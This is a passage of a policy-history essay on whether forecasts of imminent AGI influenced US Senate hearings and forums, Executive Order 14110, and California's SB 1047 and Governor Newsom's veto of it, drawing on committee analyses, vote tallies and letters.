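Yoshua Bengio said he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come "within a few years or decades". The possibility that it would come within five years worried him most, because that would leave too little time to prepare. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said many researchers saw AGI on the horizon, though he thought language models were only one part of what it would require.

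Dario Amodei gave a more exact forecast about a narrower risk, biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make them, and found that its models could fill in some of the steps missing from textbooks, but unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He expected truly autonomous AI to take longer, though perhaps not much longer. He wanted safeguards in place by 2025 or 2026.

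Blumenthal then told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was not decades away. "We're perhaps just a couple of years away," he said. None of the three had said this, and Bengio replied by repeating that it might take a few years or a couple of decades. Blumenthal had probably conflated Amodei's forecast about biological weapons with the others' forecasts about AGI. Still, he gave the date as a reason to create a new regulator quickly, so this is a clear case of a legislator using the imminent-AGI argument in 2023.

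His position had also shifted slightly. In May, he had warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientists, companies would "run circles around them." In July, after reading the witnesses' written testimony, he said he had concluded that some kind of agency was needed, and he mentioned the two-year timeline in the same speech. But he had never opposed an agency, and he also cited frightened constituents, lost jobs and Congress's failure to regulate social media. His support could not decide the outcome, because creating a regulator required many other votes.

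Hawley, his partner, listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. He described a dystopia in which two or three companies controlled AI, a fear that does not require any view on AGI.

### Schumer's closed forums

As Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer could bring a bill to the floor, so his opinion mattered more than Blumenthal's. In June 2023, he cited experts who predicted that "in just a few years the world could be wholly unrecognizable". That autumn, Schumer, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and the Democrat Martin Heinrich held nine private forums with more than 150 experts.

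*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reconstructs the forums from participants' accounts. More than 65 senators came to the first, where the guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI. The eighth forum, on December 6, was about "doomsday scenarios". Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of it.

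Schumer began that session by giving each of the 17 participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put his p(doom) in double digits. Bourgon (2023) had argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the danger in the same class as other hypothetical risks, such as physicists making a black hole in a particle accelerator. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) also called it misleading to say that AI developers were playing God. Russell told Miller that the people who answered "zero" were almost exactly those with a financial interest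 in AI.

They also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. One participant told Miller that many in the room thought it would come very soon, while the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reported that others doubted it would exist in the near term.

In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer asked how many breakthroughs separated language models from superintelligent AI, and whether other countries would hold back if the United States did. His *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) listed points of agreement, including guardrails against long-term risks and a federal role in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He named no date or bill. At the ninth forum, held later that day on national security, Schumer referred to China eight times in about 450 words. He ended the forum by calling for more investment in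 defense AI to maintain American leadership (*Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, 2023).

Rounds said it was now up to the committees. Axios (2023) had reported that industry and policymakers hoped the forums would lay significant groundwork for legislation in 2024.

### What became of the proposals

| Proposal | What it would have done | Furthest stage by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Licenses from an independent body for advanced general-purpose models, and a right to sue | Outline only; no bill |
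| Romney-led framework on extreme risks, April 2024 | Federal oversight of the largest models to prevent biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks | A bill in December 2024; no committee vote |
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | Advice to committees | Published |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate), April 2024 | A basis in law for the AI Safety Institute | Commerce Committee approval, July 2024; no floor vote |
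| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (House), September 2024 | A similar center under another name | Science Committee approval, September 2024; no floor vote |

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework combined the licensing that Altman had proposed with the lawsuits that Hawley wanted to allow. It covered "sophisticated" models, giving GPT-4 as the example, and risky uses such as facial recognition, so it was at least as much about existing AI as about AGI. The two senators published it days before a third hearing, held on September 12, where they questioned executives from Microsoft and Nvidia (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

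Senators Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King based their framework on the catastrophic-risk argument. The framework gave no date for AGI. They introduced it as a bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before the Congress and Romney's term ended, when it had no realistic chance of passing.

The AI Safety Institute already existed as a small office in the Commerce Department that tested advanced models by agreement with their developers. A statute would have made it harder for a later administration to close. Bills to establish it in statute were the mildest of the proposals, since they required no licenses or tests, and they got the furthest in Congress.

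The roadmap was the forums' main product. In it, Schumer and his three co-hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, asked Congress to raise spending on non-defense AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They noted "significant" uncertainty about AGI and a lack of agreement on what the term meant. They asked committees to define it better, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. They also wanted a framework for deciding when the government should require tests before a model's release.

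The mention of AGI in an official Senate document is some evidence that the people talking about it had influenced the agenda. But the group started by asking for a definition of AGI, which it probably would not have done if it were convinced that AGI might be two years away. The roadmap's list of forums also gave the doomsday session a calmer name, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

### Executive Order 14110

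The nearest thing to a binding federal rule was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, so he did not need a vote in Congress.

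The order's text is the best evidence that the catastrophic-risk argument mattered. The order targeted models that could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Its low threshold for biological models is hard to explain unless someone in the White House was worried about engineered pandemics. That worry could plausibly have come from Anthropic. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July that the company had briefed government officials on its biological study and that all of them found the results "disquieting". Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, later recalled that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found more to worry about.

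Much of Biden's order, however, dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI. The administration had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Biden would probably have signed some order on AI without warnings of catastrophe, but there would have been little reason for it to include the reporting rules. None of this evidence involves a forecast of AGI.

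President Trump revoked the order, as the Republican platform had promised, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The 10²⁶ threshold reappeared in California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September.

### Why there was no statute

Congress rarely passes major technology laws, whether or not AGI is under discussion, and senators said so at both hearings. In May, Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said that the Senate was designed to "slow things down", and Chris Coons of Delaware noted that Congress had failed to pass a data privacy law even though industry was asking for one. In July, Hawley complained of "absolutely zero movement" on bills about the big technology companies.

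Two other technology bills in the same Congress had support from both parties, and neither became law. In April 2024, the chairs of the two commerce committees, a Democrat in the Senate and a Republican in the House, agreed on a draft national privacy law. The roadmap also supported a strong privacy law. The House committee canceled its vote on the draft in June, and the draft did not advance. In July 2024, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, as part of a larger package, 91 to 3. A House committee approved its own version, but House leaders never held a floor vote.

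By that standard, the lack of a frontier AI statute needs no special explanation, since even a child safety package that won 91 votes in the Senate did not become law. But gridlock does not explain why frontier AI legislation never got as far as that package. Schumer was probably not the obstacle, because he brought the child safety package to the floor and had shown plenty of interest in AI. More likely, no AI bill had the support of anything close to 60 senators.

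Committee rivalry is part of the reason Congress passed no frontier AI statute. The working group acknowledged that AI does not fit neatly within any single committee's jurisdiction. Blumenthal and Hawley worked from a Judiciary subcommittee, while the Commerce Committee oversaw the department that housed the AI Safety Institute. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had pointed out in May that the two committees would have to agree on how to proceed on privacy. The progress of the institute bills fits this explanation, since each went through one committee, but they also required much less of companies.

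Industry opposition is harder to judge, because companies said different things. Altman asked Congress to require licenses. IBM's witness at the May hearing wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. Marc Andreessen, an investor who attended the second forum, had just published a manifesto that, according to Miller, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. Companies may also have lobbied privately against proposals they publicly welcomed. But opposition from the leading laboratories cannot explain why neither institute bill got a floor vote, because OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 60 organizations in October 2024 in urging Congress to authorize the institute.

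The race argument came up at nearly every stage. When Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American companies enough for China to overtake them. Amodei used the same rivalry to argue for regulation. He said controls on chips and other supplies would give the United States "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards at home. Russell, who had been in China a month earlier, thought people slightly overstated the threat. Competition with China did not stop Congress from legislating on technology. In spring 2024, Congress took about seven weeks to pass a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The race argument seems to have favored spending and measures against China over duties for American laboratories, and the roadmap's $32 billion is consistent with that.

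The 2024 election left Congress less time to legislate, since the roadmap appeared less than six months before it, but it also gave Congress a deadline. Blumenthal had said in July 2023 that nothing focuses the attention of Congress better than an election, and the witnesses agreed that AI-generated disinformation was an immediate danger. In May 2024, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections, including one against deceptive fakes of candidates. None became law, even though senators knew the exact date of the threat and expected it to affect them personally, so a firmer forecast for AGI would probably not have been enough to get a statute through the same Congress.

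## California's SB 1047: how a bill about future AI passed the legislature

While Congress held hearings, the California legislature passed a frontier AI bill in less than seven months. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and it cleared its last vote on August 29. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Committee staff had made the catastrophic-risk argument in unusually strong terms in an official document, and both houses then passed the bill by wide margins. However, the roll calls give good reasons to doubt that the argument won those votes.

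### What the bill required

The final bill kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million. LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* reported that it also covered new versions that other companies made by spending at least $10 million on further training. Legislative staff thought the computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any existing model. *AI 2027* later estimated a smaller gap, but by either estimate the bill covered no model then on the market.

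Developers of covered models would have had to:

- write and follow a safety protocol that set out which tests they would run and when they would shut a model down;
- be able to stop the training and every copy of the model under their control;
- protect the model against theft and unsafe modification;
- check before release whether it could cause a "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
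- hire an outside auditor every year;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and not punish employees who reported violations.

The bill defined a critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale by a model acting on its own, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person. This last category comes closest to what people worried about AGI fear, because it doesn't require a person to intend the harm. The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules. The bill never mentioned AGI, and none of its duties depended on when AGI would arrive.

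### Salons, sponsors and a public computing cluster

Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of AI, according to the *New York Times*, as quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's author, who supported the bill, adds that someone asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and that a few months later she heard the senator had taken her pitch to heart. Most of the blog's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, who had an interest in showing that their side had started it.

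Still, this is fairly good evidence that the catastrophic-risk argument mattered at the first stage, the decision to introduce a bill. People at San Francisco salons in 2023 very likely also discussed when AGI would arrive, but neither account mentions a date.

SB 1047 had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help write and promote a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the group behind the extinction statement. Encode Justice is a youth movement founded by Sneha Revanur, who was 19 when she testified for the bill. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared, contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that start-ups, researchers and community groups could use. According to Astral Codex Ten, someone made a deal to combine CalCompute with what the safety groups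 wanted in a single bill.

So legislators had a reason to support SB 1047 even if they dismissed talk of catastrophe, and the coalition behind it grew more mixed over time. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill in a letter that Astral Codex Ten read as mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. Elon Musk endorsed the bill two days before the Assembly vote. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes him comparing it to the regulation of any other product that could endanger the public.

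### The committee analysis of June 18

Before a California committee hears a bill, its staff write an analysis for the members. The analysis of SB 1047 by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is the best evidence that worry about advanced AI had reached the legislature. Staff opened with the *Right to Warn* letter and wrote that the bill was meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They considered the bill, with the committee's amendments, a strong framework for oversight in the face of "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction".

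They also reproduced a long passage from the Senate Judiciary Committee's earlier analysis, which quoted both the pause letter and the extinction statement and ended with a think tank's warning that governments that waited for concrete harm would almost certainly regulate too late. The passage also cited the legislature's 2018 resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles, guidelines for AI research that describe AI's risks as potentially catastrophic or existential. The legislature had therefore acknowledged existential risk six years before it passed SB 1047, though the resolution imposed no obligations.

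Staff did not forecast when dangerous models would arrive. They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. They also thought that models at the bill's threshold might turn out to be harmless, and that models a thousand times larger might exist in five years. This is the unpredictability argument, and staff drew the usual conclusion that a regulator should be able to change the threshold later.

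An earlier version of the bill also set a slow timetable. The regulator could not change the threshold until 2027, and audits would become compulsory only in 2028. Anyone who expected AGI by 2027 would have wanted the audits sooner. A later version moved them up to 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. But the final bill dropped the new state division that was supposed to accredit the auditors, which removed one practical reason to wait.

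The committee changed the text in ways that fit a fear of autonomous AI. The earlier version counted a harm only if it would have been much harder to cause without the model. Staff pointed out that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee narrowed that exception. It also removed an exemption for developers who certified in advance that their models would be safe, and replaced a vague instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a clear ban. However, the clauses about crimes by autonomous models and about full shutdown were already in the bill when it reached the committee, and probably came from Wiener and the sponsors, so the staff's language about extinction had less influence on the bill than it might seem.

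Wiener's own statement, printed in the same analysis, does not mention AGI or extinction. He praised AI's potential in medicine, climate science and wildfire forecasting, and said California should apply the "hard lessons" of a decade in which technology had grown unchecked. After the veto, he told KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that harms such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon were "not science fiction at all" and were ones "people are trying to perpetrate today".

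Members could thus read two different cases for the bill. Staff wrote about future systems that nobody could control, while the bill's author wrote about another powerful technology that needed sensible rules. A yes vote is consistent with either case, but most members who voted yes are unlikely to have had extinction in mind when the author himself avoided the word.

### "What do you think the harm is in waiting?"

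The committee heard the bill the same day. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener told members that models of the size he wanted to cover "do not exist today, but will exist in the near future". In March, *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024) had stated that developers could build them within a year. Both are predictions about when larger models would arrive, not about AGI.

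Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action, came somewhat closer. He spoke of AI that could wipe out the state's electric grid or cause another pandemic, and said current models did not pose these risks but "the next generation may".

Then Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, noted that many people considered the bill premature and asked, "What do you think the harm is in waiting?" Wiener answered by talking about data privacy and social media, where lawmakers had waited and the damage had come first. He did not make the obvious argument that AGI might arrive before the legislature returned to the subject.

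He may have believed that AGI was near but judged that arguing this would not persuade his colleagues. If so, the argument influenced him even though it did not affect the case he made to them.

The opponents objected to liability and cost, and spent little time on whether catastrophe was possible. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that nobody had told her the definition of critical harm was wrong. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to answer for what other people did with their models. The head of a small weather-forecasting company worried that he would be liable if an arsonist used his forecasts to pick a dry day, though he conceded that his current model was too small to be covered.

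Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, estimated in testimony that safety tests took weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be a single-digit percentage of the training cost. Wiener added that he had turned down requests for strict liability, a right for private citizens to sue, and government licenses, the last of which Sam Altman had proposed to Congress a year earlier.

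Two Republicans also asked questions. Josh Hoover asked why Wiener had chosen this approach. Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, said he did not think Wiener's aims were "crazy" and doubted that Congress would ever act, but he wanted more time to study such a large rewrite. Irwin, Hoover and Patterson all voted against the bill on the floor.

### The August amendments and Anthropic's letters

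Legislators made the bill stricter in June, then milder in August. Anthropic had sent a letter that summer offering to support the bill if they changed it. The company objected mainly to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator whose detailed guidance the state could enforce before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic thought the field was too young for that and preferred to let developers write their own protocols and hold them responsible if a poor protocol led to a catastrophe.

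The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved a package of amendments on August 15:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, took over some of its powers.
- The attorney general could no longer sue a developer for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but could still ask a court for an order to stop a violation.
- The criminal penalty for perjury went.
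- Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. They had to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm.

The last change, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", was substantive. "Reasonable assurance" is close to a promise about the result, whereas a developer could meet "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, and still have an accident.

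Anthropic did not get everything it had asked for. The bill still required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and Anthropic found the deadlines for reporting incidents too short and the whistleblower protections too broad. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between its own version and the original. Wiener said he had also taken advice from safety groups, academics and start-ups, so Anthropic was probably not the only cause of the changes, but they closely match its main demand. Gary Marcus, who had called for safety reviews in testimony to the US Senate, told KQED that the bill had been "watered down".

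In its August letter, signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic said it believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. People often count the letter as an endorsement, which overstates the company's support.

It also contains the closest thing to an argument that AGI was near in the fight over SB 1047. Amodei argued for acting now because AI could lend itself to serious misuse in "as little as 1-3 years" and Congress would probably not act in time. But his forecast was about cyberattacks and biological weapons, not AGI. It also resembled the forecast he gave the US Senate in July 2023, though that one ran to mid-2026 and the new one ran to August 2027.

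Amodei also thought that rapid progress made regulation urgent but the right rules harder to write, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. He wanted a law that prescribed as little as possible for now. Anthropic, whose leader expected powerful AI unusually soon, had therefore used its influence to make the bill lighter.

### The votes

The vote totals below come from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) and the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The party split in the Senate Appropriations Committee vote comes from Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), and the names of the members who voted on the Assembly floor come from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024).

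| Date in 2024 | Stage | Yes–no | Who voted how |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary | 9–0 | Two members did not vote |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization | 11–0 | Five did not vote |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations | 5–0 | Five Democrats yes; two Republicans did not vote |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32–1 | Seven did not vote; probably all 32 Democrats yes |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy | 8–0 | Three did not vote |
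| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary | 9–1 | Two did not vote |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations | 11–3 | The most votes against in any committee |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48–16 | Yes: 46 Democrats, 2 Republicans. No: 7 Democrats, 9 Republicans. Nine Democrats and six Republicans did not vote |
| August 29 | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 | Probably 30 Democrats yes, all nine Republicans no |

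The two "probably" entries are inferences from the number of senators in each party. In May the Senate had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans, which is consistent with a 32 to 1 vote with seven members not voting. By the end of August one Democrat had switched parties, leaving 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, according to Open States. Wiener's office called the August Senate vote bipartisan, but that description fits the Assembly vote better, because two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes there.

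Published counts of the two final votes differ, mainly because California legislators can add their votes after the result is known, as long as the outcome stays the same. LAist reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9 on the day. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024) gave 41 to 16 in an update the next morning. The official journal, which lists every voting member by name, records 48 to 16. Astral Codex Ten gave 49 to 15, which is the same total of 64 votes but with one more in favor and one fewer against. The journal records vote changes on several other bills that day but none on SB 1047, so 49 to 15 was probably a provisional tally or a mistake.

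The official results were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The Senate's presiding officer announced 29 to 9, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor*, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* repeats that count. The official history most likely differs because one more senator added a yes vote after the announcement.

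Floor speeches do not help explain the votes. Before the final Senate vote, Wiener briefly explained that the Assembly had narrowed the bill, and no one spoke when the presiding officer asked for debate. The Assembly's journal does not print speeches, but members took up SB 1047 after 3:33 p.m. and had finished by 3:48, so any debate was short.

### What party and deference explain

Democrats held 62 of the Assembly's 80 seats, according to Open States, and in Sacramento members of the majority usually vote for a colleague's bill. SB 1047 may therefore have passed because a well-known Democrat asked other Democrats to vote for it, rather than because of arguments that AGI is near.

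On August 28 the Assembly also voted on SB 957, a more ordinary Wiener bill that gives a rough baseline. It concerned the collection of health data on sexual orientation and gender identity. Sixty Democrats voted for it and nobody voted against it. Of those sixty, 46 voted for SB 1047, seven voted against it, and seven did not vote. Not voting has the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs 41 votes however many members take part. So about a quarter of the Democrats who supported SB 957 did not support SB 1047. There was no such gap in the Senate, which passed both bills 30 to 9 the next day.

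The Democrats who did not vote for SB 1047 were open to other AI regulation. On the same afternoon, the Assembly voted 73 to 0 for SB 942, a bill to help people recognize AI-generated content, which its supporters could defend without warning of catastrophe.

Opposition in the Senate also grew, which makes it harder to credit the bill's passage to the argument that AGI is near. Between May and August the bill became milder and its supporters collected endorsements, yet the Senate votes against it rose from one to nine. Almost all of the increase probably came from Republicans who had not voted the first time and voted no the second.

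None of this proves that warnings of catastrophe lost SB 1047 any votes. Opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta, several prominent investors and Nancy Pelosi is a simpler explanation for why 14 Democrats did not vote for it. Fear of catastrophe may also have kept some of the other 46 in favor despite that pressure. The bill had only seven votes to spare in the Assembly, so the argument would have been decisive if it had kept eight of them from defecting. But without evidence of those members' reasoning, party loyalty and deference to Wiener are enough to explain their votes.

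## Why Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, one day before his deadline. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but that would have been unusual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had received 48 votes in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate, so even if every supporter had voted to override, they would have been six votes short in the Assembly.

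### The veto message

Newsom criticized the bill as too narrow in one way and too broad in another. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

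A law regulating how models are used would answer both complaints. It would cover a small model that helps decide who gets hospital treatment, but not a huge one that drafts emails. But it would do little to prevent the harms SB 1047 targeted, because someone designing a pathogen would not register as a high-risk user. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of al-Qaeda adapting a Meta model for terrorism, and said al-Qaeda was unlikely to comply with California regulations.

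Newsom also contrasted regulating AI systems by size with evaluating their actual risks, but SB 1047 did both. Size only determined which developers had to evaluate their models. The strictest duty, to hold a model back, depended on what the evaluation found.

Newsom accepted much of the catastrophic-risk argument for the bill, including its most contested part, that government should act before anything has gone wrong. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and severe penalties for bad actors, and he said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found these passages hard to reconcile with a veto, since safety protocols were the bill's main requirement.

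Newsom's stated objection was to the evidence. He would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The wording is unclear, but a "trajectory analysis" is presumably an estimate of where AI is heading. If so, he wanted a better forecast before legislating and did not rule out basing a law on one.

Elsewhere in the veto message, Newsom set a higher standard by contrasting SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". An AI-caused pandemic cannot be a known risk in the way that a deepfake is, because it has not happened. Applying this standard consistently would therefore mean waiting for a catastrophe before regulating, which Newsom said the state could not do.

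Newsom did not mention AGI or extinction in his veto message, and he gave no timeline for AI progress. He wrote that AI capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace", but he concluded that rules must be adaptable, not that they were urgent. His reasoning is closer to the argument that AI progress is unpredictable than to the argument that AGI is near, and he used it to oppose a bill.

Supporters of the bill had given Newsom reasons to act quickly. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to him on August 7 about severe risks from "the next generation of AI" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). Two weeks later, Anthropic's letter told him that serious misuse might be one to three years away. If he had believed that, he would have had a strong reason not to spend a year on further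 study. He chose further study anyway, announcing with the veto that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others would carry out the trajectory analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). So he probably either wasn't persuaded by the short forecasts or thought other things mattered more.

The public case for the bill did not rely on AGI, even when an AGI forecaster made it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who published *AI 2027* the following April, told the Associated Press that investment was growing very fast and that this was "a crazy amount of power" for a private company to control unaccountably (ABC News, *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*).

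Readers of Newsom's veto message disagreed about whether he meant the reasons he gave. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really opposed SB 1047 for leaving out small models. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the bill's weakness was not the actual reason for the veto and that Newsom was mostly concerned with how people use AI. Opponents of the bill accepted his explanation. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the veto a win for evidence-based regulation.

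### What Newsom said before he decided

In public, Newsom had talked more about the economy. In May he said at an AI symposium that he did not want to overregulate an important industry, according to CALO News. On September 17, with the bill on his desk, he said at Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) also quotes him saying that a few years of signing the wrong bills could have "a profound impact" on the state's competitiveness.

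This argument resembles the race argument, except that California is competing with other places to host the industry. It is equally strong whether AGI is two or fifty years away.

At the same event, Newsom said that he was weighing which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and that some of the other AI bills before him were "more surgical". He did not dismiss the hypothetical risks, and spoke of a deep responsibility to address "those more extreme concerns that I think many of us have", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

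He told the same newspaper that he had stood backstage while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign SB 1047. He said it was one of those rare bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but the remark suggests that he was undecided less than two weeks before the veto, and that speaking to him personally mattered a good deal.

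Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his while SB 1047 was moving through the legislature. He had made the August amendments partly to improve the bill's chances with Newsom, who faced a large budget deficit. The weekend he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also vetoed a requirement for human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, but he said he had offered that bill's backers amendments that they did not accept. If the size threshold was his real objection to SB 1047, he could have asked Wiener to change it months earlier. He apparently didn't, so the threshold looks like a reason he arrived at late. But this inference rests on Wiener's account, and a governor with hundreds of bills to read may not form a view of each until it reaches his desk.

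Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, suggested to KQED that people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the industry and may have thought a veto was safer. On this account, Newsom vetoed the bill out of caution about the economy.

### Letters from Congress

Zoe Lofgren drew the contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical risks six weeks before the Dreamforce speech, in an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren, a Democrat from San José and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, thought the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes and lost jobs. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, and said that the standardized tests a developer would need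 did not yet exist.

Her other objections were economic. She expected developers to stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for what others did with them, and feared that some companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold products from California, as Meta had just done in Europe. She supported the public computing cluster and whistleblower protections.

Four days later, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that whatever one thought about "Terminator" risks, they were "not the focus of this legislation". The bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banks, which he called catastrophic but not necessarily existential harms. The legislature passes bills one at a time, and he listed nine others that dealt with present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. He also thought that a state that waited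 for complete standards would never legislate.

His reply fairly described the text. But in June, Assembly staff had called the bill a strong framework in the face of possible human extinction, so Lofgren had not made up the association.

On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House took the complaint to Newsom and asked him to veto the bill. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). They said the bill also overemphasized "extreme misuse scenarios," a category that included the pathogens and cyberattacks that Wiener had just called the bill's real subject.

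Four days after the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that the bill was better but still lacked a basis in evidence. They argued that the way to stop biological and chemical weapons was for federal rules to control the physical tools for making them. They also warned that the American lead over China in AI was "by no means guaranteed".

A footnote in this letter contains a rare explicit reference to AGI in the fight over SB 1047. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. They cited a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which examines whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, not how close those models are to AGI. Still, the footnote shows that two influential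 Democrats knew of the claim that AGI was emerging and counted it against the bill.

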